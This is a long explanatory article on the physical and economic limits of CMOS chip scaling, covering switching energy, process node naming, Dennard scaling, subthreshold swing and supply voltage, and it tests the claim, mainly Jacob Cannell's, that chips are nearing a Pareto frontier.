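# Limits of CMOS scaling and the claim that chip technology is approaching a Pareto frontier

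## Transistors, process nodes and the measures of progress

Manufacturers use complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) technology to build almost all digital chips, including the processors that train and run AI systems. CMOS logic circuits use n-type and p-type transistors working in pairs. From the 1960s onwards, chipmakers improved their products mainly by making transistors smaller. For decades, smaller transistors switched faster and with less energy, cost less to make, and allowed chipmakers to fit more of them on a chip.

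Those gains no longer occur together. One explanation is that chip technology is approaching a Pareto frontier, a boundary at which one quality can improve only if another gets worse. Whether this is true depends on which qualities one measures, most of which stem from the behaviour of a single transistor.

### How a CMOS circuit switches, and why switching costs energy

A transistor is a voltage-controlled switch. Current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a short strip of silicon called the channel. A thin layer of insulator separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate. When the gate voltage passes a level called the threshold voltage, the gate's electric field allows current to flow through the channel. An n-type transistor turns on when its gate voltage is high, and a p-type transistor turns on when its gate voltage is low.

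A good switch passes a large current when on, passes almost none when off, and changes quickly between the two, in the summary of Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a newsletter article on chipmaking. These demands conflict. A transistor with a low threshold is fast but leaks more current when off. Chipmakers therefore want several thresholds on the same chip, and imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes ways to tune them so that some transistors suit high performance and others very low power. (imec is a Belgian research centre that develops chip technology with the large manufacturers.)

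The simplest CMOS circuit is the inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. A p-type transistor connects the output to the supply voltage, an n-type transistor connects the output to ground, and a single input wire runs to both gates. If the input is low, the p-type transistor is on and the n-type is off, so the output rises to the supply voltage. If the input is high, the transistors switch states and the output falls to zero. In either state one transistor is off, so no current path runs from supply to ground and an ideal inverter at rest uses no power. This made CMOS attractive for large circuits. Real transistors leak a little current even when off, and with billions of them on a chip the total leakage is significant.

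More complicated logic is built the same way, with more transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts 368 transistors in a compact circuit that multiplies two four-bit whole numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion.

Switching an inverter uses energy because everything connected to its output stores charge. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Digital Circuits (III)* (2005) lists three places where this happens: the gates of the transistors that the output drives, the wire that leads to them, and the inverter's own drains. Together they act as a capacitor of capacitance C. To raise the output from zero to the supply voltage V, the supply must deliver a charge of CV at voltage V, which takes an energy of CV². The capacitor stores only half of this, ½CV², because its own voltage rises gradually from zero. The other half becomes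 heat in the p-type transistor. When the output later falls, the capacitor discharges to ground and the stored half becomes heat in the n-type transistor. Each full cycle therefore converts CV² of energy to heat.

That result does not depend on how good the transistor is. LibreTexts' *Speed and power in CMOS circuits* shows why. The heat produced at each instant is the current multiplied by the voltage across the transistor, and when this is added up over the whole rise of the output, time cancels out and only C and V remain. A transistor with less resistance therefore switches faster but wastes just as much energy. To save switching energy in ordinary CMOS, engineers have to reduce the capacitance, lower the voltage or switch less often.

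For a whole chip the dynamic power, meaning the power that goes into switching, is

P = αCV²f

Here P is the power in watts, C is the total capacitance of the circuits in farads, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency, the number of clock cycles per second. The activity factor α is the share of the capacitance that charges and discharges in an average clock cycle. Most of a chip sits still on any given tick, and Ho and colleagues take α to be around 10% in practical devices. (Some textbooks put a ½ in front, because they count each rise or fall separately instead of counting full cycles.)

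Ho and colleagues put the capacitance of on-chip wire at about 2 picofarads per centimetre, or 0.2 microfarads per kilometre, and modern chips contain kilometres of it. If a tenth of the wire charges and discharges in each cycle of the H100's 1.83-gigahertz clock, one kilometre dissipates about 15 watts at 0.65 volts and less than 4 watts at half that voltage.

Voltage is the most powerful term in the formula because it enters as a square, but a lower voltage also makes the circuit slower. In the simple model that MIT OpenCourseWare uses, the time an inverter takes to switch is proportional to

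CV / (V − V_T)²

where V_T is the threshold voltage. Take a threshold of 0.3 volts and lower the supply from 0.8 to 0.6 volts. Each cycle then costs 44% less energy, and each switch takes about twice as long. Delay in today's very short transistors responds less steeply than this model implies, though in the same direction. The delay matters because a clock cycle has to leave time for a long chain of gates to switch one after another, typically 20 to 50 of them in a complex circuit. So even a single inverter, with its design fixed, offers a choice between speed and energy. A better manufacturing process improves the terms of that choice: shorter channels carry more current, and smaller parts have less capacitance.

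### Why node names measure nothing

Manufacturers introduce new processes in generations, called process nodes, with names such as N3, N2 or 18A. Node names used to give the size of the chip's smallest feature, which was 130 nanometres (nm) on a 130 nm chip, and an engineer could infer something about cost and energy from the number. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) says this changed more than a decade ago, when packing circuits more tightly became difficult and manufacturers turned to other methods, such as transistors that use the vertical dimension. Density kept rising, and marketing departments kept reducing the number in the name even though it no longer referred to anything physical.

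N2, the "2 nanometre" node, shows how far node names have moved from physical dimensions. On imec's roadmap, as Always Be Curious reports it, N2 has a contacted poly pitch (CPP), the smallest centre-to-centre distance between neighbouring transistor gates, of 48 nm. The closest metal wires are 22 nm apart, also from centre to centre.

Designers assemble chips from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a small logic function. The cells in a library share one height, about 132 nm in imec's version of N2, and vary in width according to their function. Multiplying CPP by cell height gives the cell area, here roughly 6,300 square nanometres. This is the library's basic unit of area, not the size of any particular cell, and it indicates logic density far better than the node's name does.

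The imec figures describe a generic node, and real processes differ from it. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives Intel's 18A, a competing process in the same class, a CPP of 50 nm and a cell height of 160 nm in its denser version. The resulting cell area of 8,000 square nanometres is about a quarter larger than that of imec's N2. The same article gives the older N3 node from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC a CPP of 45 nm, which is tighter than imec's figure for N2. According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, no standard fixes these dimensions across companies, so "2 nm" from three manufacturers can mean three different combinations of pitches.

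A node's name also doesn't indicate how large a step it is over the previous node. If the 3 and 2 in node names were lengths, moving from one to the other would multiply density by 2.25. TSMC announced a density gain of a little over 1.15 times for N2 over its previous node, along with either 30% less power or 15% more speed, according to the chip analyst Scotten Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*. As with the inverter, a customer can take the improvement as lower energy or higher speed, but not both in full. Jones also noted that TSMC's conference paper gave only relative comparisons and no pitches, so outsiders have to work out the dimensions themselves.

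### Four measures of progress

People often use "Moore's law" to mean that computers keep getting better. That improvement covers at least four separate quantities: transistor density, operations per joule, speed, and operations per dollar.

Strictly, Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on an integrated circuit had been doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years. The observation was economic from the start. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a chip cost about the same to make however many components it held, so doubling the components halved the cost of each. Density rose as cost per transistor fell for so long that people came to use "Moore's law" for both trends. The 1.15-times density gain that TSMC announced for N2 is well below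 the old pace, since doubling density would take five such steps. However, one step by one company is weak evidence of a trend, and imec's roadmap projects larger density gains.

Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes growth in the number of operations a computer performs per joule of energy. For AI chips the usual unit is the floating-point operation per joule (FLOP/J), which is the same as FLOP per second per watt because a watt is a joule per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers in a format that can hold fractions. Ho and colleagues cite figures showing that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and about every 2.7 years afterwards. Writing in Electronic Design, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger gave similar doubling times of 1.6 and 2.6 years and attributed the slowdown to the physics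 of CMOS scaling. Over a decade, efficiency grows about 100-fold at the earlier rate Ho and colleagues cite and about 13-fold at the later one.

These figures describe computers at full load. Laptops and phones spend most of their time idle, and *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (Koomey, 2016) reported that their efficiency in typical use improved faster than their peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016. For chips that spend weeks training an AI model, peak efficiency is the relevant measure.

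*What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026 by the research institute Epoch AI, has the latest estimate for AI chips. It reports that leading chips have become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, with efficiency doubling every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, since growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, and doubling in 2.7 years takes growth of only 29% a year. The 2.7-year figure is probably the error, because Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), paired the same 40% with a doubling every two years.

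Other estimates are slightly lower than 40%. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, an improvement of 32% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that whole machines improved by 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips. These rates all correspond to a doubling every two to two and a half years. AI chips have thus improved somewhat faster than processors in general have since 2000, but much more slowly than computers did before then.

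A chip's speed can mean how fast its circuits switch, which sets the clock frequency, or how many operations it completes per second. Rising frequency was the main source of better processor performance from the mid-1980s until about 2004, when heat ended the rise. Desktop processors had passed the H100's 1.83 gigahertz by 2002. Measured in operations per second, Epoch AI estimates that performance per AI chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, doubling roughly every year and a half. Since clock frequencies have hardly changed, nearly all of that growth came from doing more operations at once, with more transistors, designs that suit AI arithmetic, and shorter number formats.

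Operations per dollar is the measure that matters most directly to buyers of compute, and the one least directly tied to transistor physics. Epoch AI calculated it for each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by dividing the total peak performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. It grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The calculation weights each operation by the number of bits it handles, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not raise the result.

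The 49% figure comes from a series that covers only twelve quarters and was almost flat until the middle of 2024. Most of the rise came afterwards, as buyers moved to a single new generation of Nvidia chips, Blackwell. Across chip generations since the early 2010s, Epoch AI finds that operations per dollar have doubled about every 2.5 years, or grown 32% a year. The measure also depends on who sells the chip. Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin, while the analysis counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made. A price war could raise operations per dollar without any change in the technology, and a shortage could lower it.

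The four quantities depend on different things, so they can slow at different times, and they already have. Gains in operations per joule slowed around 2000, and clock frequencies levelled off a few years later. Cost per transistor stopped keeping pace with Moore's law around 2012, according to data in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, while density kept rising. The same review concludes that the cost and energy advantages of scaling "have nearly stopped". AI chips still do a third more work per joule every year, which is possible because specialised circuits and shorter number formats can improve a chip even when smaller transistors contribute little. "The end of Moore's law" can therefore mean that transistors have stopped getting denser, that they have stopped getting cheaper, or, in looser use, that computers have stopped getting faster or more efficient, and evidence for one of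 these is not evidence for the others.

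## What it means to say that chips are approaching a Pareto frontier

Improving a chip's speed, energy use, density or cost tends to worsen at least one of the others, so there is rarely one best design. Engineers can still rule out some designs, usually by using Pareto dominance.

Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, define dominance as follows. Suppose there are m measures, each scored so that lower is better, and let x_i and y_i be the scores of designs X and Y on measure i. Then X dominates Y if and only if

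x_i ≤ y_i for every i from 1 to m, and x_i < y_i for at least one i.

Design X dominates design Y if X is no worse than Y on any measure and better on at least one. If neither design dominates the other and their scores differ, the two are incomparable. A design is Pareto optimal if no feasible design dominates it, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such designs. From any point on the frontier, improving one measure means making another worse.

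Take four invented designs for the same arithmetic circuit, scored on the energy that one operation uses and the time it takes.

| Design | Energy per operation (picojoules) | Delay (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 1.8 |

B uses less energy than D and finishes sooner, so B dominates D. Someone who cares only about energy and delay has no reason to build D. In every other pair, one design uses less energy and the other is faster, so neither dominates. This leaves A, B and C on the frontier. D is off it even though D uses less energy than A and is faster than C. The choice among A, B and C depends on how much extra energy a buyer would accept to save a nanosecond, which the frontier doesn't show.

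A and C could be the same circuit run at two voltages. According to *Theoretical complexity analysis of many-cores on a single chip* (2025), over a wide range of supply voltages, energy is proportional to the square of the voltage and delay is roughly proportional to its inverse, so energy multiplied by delay squared stays about constant. Halving the voltage therefore quarters the energy and doubles the delay, which turns A into C. The rule breaks down near the transistors' threshold voltage, where delay rises much more steeply as the voltage falls.

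### Three frontiers

A frontier depends on which designs count as feasible. Discussions of chip limits use at least three different answers, often without saying which.

The narrowest frontier covers a single manufacturing process. A designer working with TSMC's N2 process takes its transistors and wires as given, and chooses the circuits, gate sizes, threshold voltages and supply voltage. The best of these choices form a process frontier. *Energy Calculus* (2026), a paper on energy accounting in computers, applies the same procedure to a single component. It plots the time and energy of every implementation and operating point, then discards the dominated ones. Chipmakers routinely get close to the process frontier because design software searches the options for them, but they don't always reach it. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) mentions an optimisation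 method for gate sizes and device parameters that saved 30% of the power in Intel chips.

A new process moves this frontier. *VLSI Systems for signal processing and Communications* (2021) describes the whole energy–delay curve shifting towards lower energy and lower delay. Researchers who study technical change in general use a similar picture. *Measurement of the evolution of technology* (2018) describes a "technology frontier" made up of the points that engineers can only just reach at the current state of the art. Earlier work used such frontiers to measure progress in clipper ships, propeller aircraft and power transistors.

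Beyond every process frontier lies the best that any CMOS process could allow, including processes that nobody has developed. Nobody can observe this CMOS frontier. Researchers have to derive it from physics, together with a decision about which inventions still count as CMOS. Ho and colleagues use five criteria:

- The logic is digital.
- Electric charge represents the state of the computation.
- Most operations are irreversible, so the circuit loses the energy it stored as heat.
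- Memory and logic are separate.
- The chip contains no engineered nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotube wires.

Under these criteria, they estimate that energy efficiency could rise to about 200 times that of Nvidia's H100. This is only one end of the frontier. Their model includes the number of transistor switches, the length and capacitance of the wires, and the voltage, but not delay, so it doesn't show how much speed would be lost in making a chip that efficient.

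The widest frontier covers any computer that physics permits. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd derived such limits from the speed of light, Planck's constant and the gravitational constant, and warned that computers may never reach them. According to Markov, Lloyd's limits would let Moore's law continue for another 150 years and a similar calculation would give it 600, results he considers too loose to constrain practical computers. The semiconductor industry's consensus at the time was that it would continue for another 10 to 20 years, on technological and economic grounds.

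The claim that chips are approaching a Pareto frontier is about the CMOS frontier. Good designs have always been near the process frontier, so the claim would be true but trivial if it were about that. It would be false if it were about all possible computers, because chips are still very far from that frontier.

Predictions of what CMOS can do have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic, and Markov gives an example of each. According to a standard optics formula, 193 nm light should not print features much smaller than 69 nm. Manufacturers nevertheless used it for nodes from 45 nm down to 14 nm, partly by altering the patterns on their masks to compensate for blurring. The industry's roadmap once forecast 10 GHz processors at the 45 nm node, but the actual ones ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

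### Cannell's claim

Jacob Cannell made the claim in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long been interested in AI. Most of the essay is about the human brain, which Cannell compares with physical limits on operations per joule, operations per unit of volume, and delay. He also assesses how well the brain's circuits are organised and how much it learns from its data. He wanted to know how far AI hardware could still improve after matching the brain, which affects how suddenly AI might overtake people. In 2023 he condensed the argument into six points.

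1. Components bottom out at a few nanometres. A computer consists of parts that are themselves simpler computers, down to elements about the size of a molecule. Cannell believes that further shrinkage is impossible in practice.

2. Reliable switching takes a multiple of the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, the minimum heat released when a circuit erases one bit. (T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy.) If an energy barrier of height E protects a bit, thermal noise defeats it with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). At E = kT ln 2 that probability is one half, so the bit is no better than a coin toss. Each additional 2.3 kT makes errors ten times rarer. An error rate of one in 10²⁰ takes a barrier about 66 times the Landauer limit.

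3. Wires count as components. A piece of wire is a computer whose output equals its input, only in a different place. An ordinary wire therefore has a minimum energy cost for every nanometre that a bit travels. Light can carry a signal without this loss, but its wavelength is about a thousand times that of an electron in a circuit, which makes optical parts too bulky for the short connections that dominate a chip.

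4. Reversible computing trades away size and speed. A computer that never erased a bit could in theory avoid the Landauer limit. It would have to keep its intermediate results, however, and it would lose the error correction that ordinary circuits get automatically by erasing at every step. It would also be very sensitive to noise.

5. The brain is near the frontier for practical 10-watt computers. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. Cannell argues that this is a good use of 10 watts, because a slow machine can afford to keep a very large memory in constant use.

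6. "Computers are approaching the same pareto frontier", though in a different region of the design space, and shrinkage is nearing its end.

The claim excludes reversible and quantum computers, which Cannell calls exotic hardware. A footnote in *Brain Efficiency* defines "practical" as irreversible. Cannell accepts that exotic machines could be much more energy-efficient, but expects brain-sized ones to arrive only after conventional computers have matched human intelligence.

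Simulations give some support to the speed penalty in his fourth point. *Quantum Computer Control using Novel, Hybrid Semiconductor-Superconductor Electronics* (2019) compares ordinary CMOS with an adiabatic circuit, which charges and discharges gradually to lose less energy as heat. The adiabatic circuit's energy per operation falls in proportion to clock speed, while the CMOS circuit's stays flat over most of the range. The penalty may still be tolerable, since *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (2026) found that adiabatic logic had its best combinations of energy and delay at gigahertz speeds and used up to 5.3 times less energy than an estimate for a comparable CMOS adder.

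Cannell's frontier also covers more kinds of hardware than the one Ho and colleagues estimate. It includes the brain, which fails at least two of their criteria for CMOS because it uses analogue signals and computes in the same synapses that store its memories. A chip could therefore reach the CMOS frontier and still fall short of Cannell's.

His claim also leaves more room for progress than its wording suggests. In the essay, he estimates that the graphics processors of 2021 used 10 to 100 times the minimum energy needed by any irreversible device "doing all the same logic at the same speed and error rates". Changing the logic is a separate source of gains. He estimates that a brain-sized AI would need about a kilowatt on existing processors, and expects brain-like hardware and better software to eventually cut this to about 10 watts. Even with the same logic, closing a hundredfold gap would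 take about fifteen years at the recent pace of improvement in AI chips.

### The economic version

The Splitting Infinity blog essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* reaches a related conclusion, mainly from history. It predicts that the real cost of a unit of useful computing will flatten out and that progress will end in perhaps 30 years. It argues that engineers try many ways of making a product, settle on the efficient ones and eventually run out of better ideas. The semiconductor industry has already tried a great deal; for example, it has twice considered and rejected X-rays for printing chips. The author expects at least another 25 years of innovation, much of it small refinements, but is less certain of these conclusions than usual.

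Cannell's frontier has several dimensions, but this one measures only cost per useful operation, so it involves no trade-offs and reduces to a single number, the lowest achievable cost. The physical and economic limits may be reached at different times. Manufacturers might stop well short of the physical limits because the last improvements would cost more than buyers would pay. Prices could also keep falling after the technology stops improving, as the essay expects. It estimates that any country can obtain chip technology that is about ten years old. Once the leaders stop improving their technology, everyone else catches up, competition cuts margins, and buyers can keep the same hardware for decades.

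Part of the essay's case against alternatives to CMOS is that many people have tried them and none has replaced it. These failures are evidence, but they date from a period when any alternative had to overtake a technology that was itself improving quickly. Markov noted in 2014 that CMOS, even after slowing down, was still improving faster than the most viable emerging technologies. As CMOS slows further, the past failures of alternatives become weaker evidence that future ones will fail.

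Its argument about AI is weaker. The essay argues that AI is unlikely to revolutionise chip design because optimising logic, placing components and routing wires are NP-hard problems. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance of such a problem exactly in a reasonable time. But as Emmerich and Deutz explain, NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a particular instance may be much easier. Chip designers already rely on approximate solutions, and NP-hardness doesn't measure how far those fall short of the best layout, which is what matters in practice.

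### How the choice of measures changes the verdict

Suppose the four invented designs also differ in manufacturing cost, at $30 for A, $25 for B, $20 for C and $10 for D. B no longer dominates D, because D is cheaper. All four designs are now on the frontier, although D's circuit has not changed.

Emmerich and Deutz point out that, in general, adding a measure leaves incomparable designs incomparable but can make a dominated design optimal. Adding a constraint can also make a dominated design optimal. If a patent prevented anyone from building B, D would join the frontier even with energy and delay as the only measures, because only B dominated it. Excluding exotic hardware is a constraint of this kind. If a reversible computer could beat today's chips on every measure, ruling it out would put those chips closer to the frontier without improving them.

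With enough measures, almost everything is optimal. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, calculated the probability that one of two randomly chosen solutions dominates the other. If the m measures are independent and there are no ties, it is

1 / 2^(m−1)

If the measures are independent, the chance that one of two random designs beats the other on all of them is one half for two measures, one eighth for four and one in 64 for seven. In artificially generated optimisation problems, fewer than 5% of solutions were Pareto-optimal with two measures, about half with seven and over 99% with twenty. A claim that chips are near the frontier on a long list of qualities therefore carries little information.

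The claim that chips are approaching a Pareto frontier seems plausible now but would have seemed odd in 1990, partly because speed, cost and efficiency no longer improve together. Allmendinger and colleagues note that dominance is more likely when measures are positively correlated. When all three measures improved together, a new chip usually dominated an old one. Now there are more pairs of chips in which neither dominates the other. That alone makes the industry look as if it has reached a frontier, whether or not CMOS is close to its limits.

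Programmability makes an especially large difference to which chips are on the frontier. Markov cites specialised chips that made video decoding 500 times more efficient and simulations of biological molecules 100 times faster. Such a chip dominates a general-purpose processor on speed and energy at its own task. But it is expensive to design and often can't run a new algorithm, so a buyer who values flexibility would put both on the frontier. AI chips are a milder case. As Ho and colleagues describe, moving from general-purpose processors to graphics processors, and then to chips built for machine learning, lets many arithmetic units share the same control logic. This saves energy on each operation but narrows the range of uses, so some of what looks like progress on energy alone is movement along the frontier when programmability is also counted.

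The brain comparison depends on a similar choice. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* observed that birds fly very efficiently per calorie, while planes are much faster and can use cheap fuel. The brain evolved when food was scarce and cooling was difficult. Both problems are less severe for a data centre, so its owners may have little interest in 10-watt computers, even if the brain is the best possible one. Cannell replied that electricity isn't free and would limit the total number of such AI systems. That is a reasonable point about large deployments, but it concerns the size of the power budget, not whether the brain is on the frontier.

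### What would count for and against the claim

The existence of trade-offs is weak evidence that CMOS is near its limits. Designers in 1990 also had to choose between speed and energy because they were working near the frontier of a particular process, yet CMOS improved enormously afterward. Comparing the frontiers of successive processes provides useful evidence.

One way to do this is to use the hypervolume, a measure that Allmendinger and colleagues discuss. It is the area that a frontier dominates, out to a chosen reference point, or the volume when more than two quantities are compared. With a reference point of 5 picojoules and 3 nanoseconds, the frontier of A, B and C dominates an area of 6.2, and D adds nothing to it. A new design on the same process, with an energy of 3 picojoules and a delay of 1.2 nanoseconds, would fill part of the gap between A and B and raise the area to 6.4.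 If a new process instead cut the energy of A, B and C by 30% each, the area would grow to 7.3. These values depend on the reference point and the units, so they are useful only for comparing frontiers on the same scale.

If CMOS is approaching its limits, each new process frontier should improve on the last by less, even as manufacturers spend as much or more on development. Eventually the frontiers should start to cross, with new processes that are denser but more expensive per transistor, or more efficient only at low speeds. A single disappointing generation would be weak evidence, since a company can make poor choices. Several processes in a row that improved density, energy, speed and cost together by the margins of the 1990s would be strong evidence against the claim. A working irreversible circuit that used less energy than Cannell's supposed minimum would directly refute part of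 it.

Such a test is fair only if both sides agree in advance on what counts as CMOS. Otherwise a defender of the claim could dismiss any large improvement as something other than CMOS. The term has already broadened. Traditional CMOS used flat transistors, but in the 2010s manufacturers switched to FinFETs, in which the channel stands up as a thin fin with the gate wrapped around it. Ho and colleagues, who count FinFETs as CMOS, report that they leak orders of magnitude less current than flat transistors. Someone who had defined the frontier by flat transistors in 2005 would later have had to either admit that the industry had passed it or redefine CMOS.

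TSMC's 30% cut in power for N2 would lower design B's energy to 1.4 picojoules without changing its delay. Using N2 for 15% more speed at the same power would instead cut the delay to about 1.2 nanoseconds and the energy to about 1.7 picojoules, because each operation draws that power for less time. Either version dominates the old B, and N2 is also about 15% denser, so the frontier is still moving outwards on energy, speed and density. But if a finished N2 wafer costs over about 15% more than one from the previous node, each transistor becomes more expensive, and neither process dominates the other once cost is included.

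## Why supply voltage stopped falling, and what heat does to a chip

In the 1990s chipmakers lowered the supply voltage as they shrank the transistors, which let each new process save energy and increase speed at the same time. The decline stalled in the early 2000s at a little above 1 volt. The voltage has since fallen only to about 0.7 volts, although transistors have become far smaller.

### Dennard scaling

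Shortening a transistor's channel on its own does harm. The drain's electric field reaches further under the gate, the threshold voltage drops, and the transistor no longer turns off properly. Robert Dennard's group at IBM found a way round this. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, proposed dividing every dimension of the transistor by the same factor, k, and every voltage by k as well. An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, so the fields stay as they were. The other effects follow in order:

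1. Capacitance is proportional to the area of the gate divided by the thickness of the insulator beneath it. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so the capacitance C falls by k.
2. The channel carries the same current per unit of width, and it is k times narrower. The current I falls by k.
3. Switching takes a time proportional to CV/I. All three quantities fall by k, so the delay also falls by k and the clock can run k times faster.
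4. The power of each circuit is voltage times current, so it falls by k².
5. Each circuit takes up k² times less area. Power per unit of area therefore stays the same.

With k = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many circuits, runs 40% faster and gives off no more heat.

If the voltage stays fixed and the clock still speeds up by a factor of k, the energy of a switching cycle, CV², falls only by a factor of k. The higher frequency cancels that saving, so each circuit uses as much power as before. The same area now holds k² times as many circuits, so power per area also grows by a factor of k², which means it roughly doubles for k = 1.4.

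| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per circuit | 1/k | 1/k |
| Clock frequency | k | k |
| Energy per switching cycle | 1/k³ | 1/k |
| Power per circuit | 1/k² | 1 |
| Circuits per area | k² | k² |
| Power per area | 1 | k² |

Dennard's group tested the first set of rules with k = 5, cutting the channel from about 5 micrometres to 1 and the gate insulator from 100 nm to 20 nm. After rescaling, the small transistor's electrical behaviour closely matched the large one's, and its threshold had dropped from about 2 volts to 0.4.

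Manufacturers followed the rules only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reports that the supply stayed at 5 volts from the 2-micrometre processes of the early 1980s to the half-micrometre processes of the mid-1990s. Manufacturers could keep it there because they had just moved to CMOS from circuits with only n-type transistors, which used about ten times the power. The voltage then fell in step with feature size until the 130 nm node, where it stalled. Chips got hotter even while voltage was falling. Power per area rose 30-fold over the period the paper covers, mainly because designers doubled clock frequency with each generation, well beyond what faster transistors alone would have given them. Once voltage stopped falling, designers could no longer rely on lower voltage to offset the heat from faster clocks.

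### The 60-millivolt limit

Dennard scaling needs the threshold voltage to fall along with the supply, and the threshold can't fall far. The electrons in a transistor's source have a spread of thermal energies. When the transistor is off, the gate maintains an energy barrier in the channel, and only the most energetic electrons get over it. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises. To cut the current by a factor of ten, the gate voltage has to drop by at least

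(kT/q) ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts at room temperature

where k is now Boltzmann's constant instead of the scaling factor, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. Engineers call the actual figure for a given transistor its subthreshold swing. Nothing in the formula depends on the transistor's size or on how well anyone makes it.

An on-off current ratio of a million requires a gate voltage of at least 0.36 volts, or 60 millivolts for each factor of ten. With a swing of 90 millivolts per factor of ten, typical of the flat transistors of around 2000, it requires 0.54 volts. Lowering the threshold voltage by 60 millivolts, with everything else fixed, multiplies the off current by ten if the swing is ideal, and by somewhat less if it isn't. A chip that loses 30 watts to leakage could then lose 300.

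Dennard's group wrote in 1974 that their transistor did not scale below the threshold. This hardly mattered at a threshold of 0.4 volts, but dividing by five again would have given 0.08 volts, and an off current only about 20 times smaller than the current at the threshold. They also considered cooling the chip, since the swing is proportional to temperature. But a single scaling step of k = 1.4 would require running the chip at about −59°C, and cold silicon conducts differently, which upsets the other scaling rules.

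Chipmakers could have lowered the supply voltage while keeping the threshold voltage fixed, but that would have saved energy by making transistors slower. This is a move along a process's existing frontier between speed and energy, whereas Dennard scaling had moved the frontier by improving both.

### How low the voltage can go

Estimates of the lowest usable supply voltage run from 36 millivolts to half a volt, largely because they answer different questions.

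The lowest is for an inverter that merely works. In a long chain, each inverter has to restore the signal it receives, or the signal fades away. Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues (2004), in *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling*, give the minimum voltage for this as

V_min = 2(kT/q) ln(1 + S/60 mV)

where S is the subthreshold swing. An ideal swing of 60 millivolts gives 36 millivolts, and a swing of 90 gives about 48. Their simulated inverters did work at 48 millivolts, although the signal moved by less than 30. Ho and colleagues consider 36 millivolts unrealistic for a real processor. Current would differ between on and off by a factor of only about four, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

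A higher figure comes from asking which voltage uses the least energy. The energy of a task is

E = CV² + I_leak × V × t

where C is the capacitance that the task charges, I_leak is the leakage current and t is the time the task takes. Lowering V shrinks the first term. Below the threshold, however, t grows exponentially, and every idle transistor leaks for all of that time. In a simulated chain of 50 inverters, Zhai and colleagues found the least energy at 0.2 volts. Raising the threshold doesn't help in this range, because it cuts the leakage and lengthens the task by the same factor. A better swing would. According to *Minimum Energy Digital Computing With Steep Subthreshold Swing Tunnel FETs*, the best voltage and the least energy are both proportional to it.

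At such voltages a circuit may run hundreds of times slower, so maintaining the same overall speed requires spreading the work over many more circuits. In *Limits of Parallelism and Boosting in Dim Silicon*, Pinckney, Dreslinski and colleagues (2013) simulated 12 scientific programs on up to 64 processor cores. With leakage as the only obstacle, the best voltage for a 32 nm process was about 0.3 volts. When they included the overhead of dividing up the work and moving data between cores, the best voltage for most programs rose to between 0.2 and 0.4 volts above the threshold. Energy use fell to about a quarter of its level at normal voltage, and a typical program needed 12 cores to finish as quickly as it had on one. Ho and colleagues cite a similar estimate of half a volt in practice, with 0.2 volts to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 more to deliver enough current.

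Chips run at 0.7 volts partly because silicon costs more than electricity. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. A lower voltage could save about $2,250 of that electricity, but few buyers would pay for the 12 times as much silicon needed to do the same work. AI work is easier to divide among processors than most scientific programs are, but buyers would still have to pay for the extra silicon.

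Some chips do run at lower voltages where electricity matters more. Intel's 2022 chip for mining Bitcoin ran its logic at 0.355 volts, well below the supposed practical floor, and at 1.35 to 1.6 gigahertz, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Details Its Bitcoin-Mining 'Bonanza Mine' Chips and 3,600-Watt Miner*. Mining suits low voltage unusually well because the chip's 258 identical engines repeat one calculation endlessly, so few transistors sit idle and leak. Supplying the power was awkward, because halving the voltage at a given power doubles the current. A 700-watt processor at 0.355 volts would draw nearly 2,000 amperes. Intel wired 25 groups of chips in series so that one 8.875-volt supply gave each group its 0.355 volts, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Unveils BonanzaMine, A Bitcoin Accelerator ASIC*.

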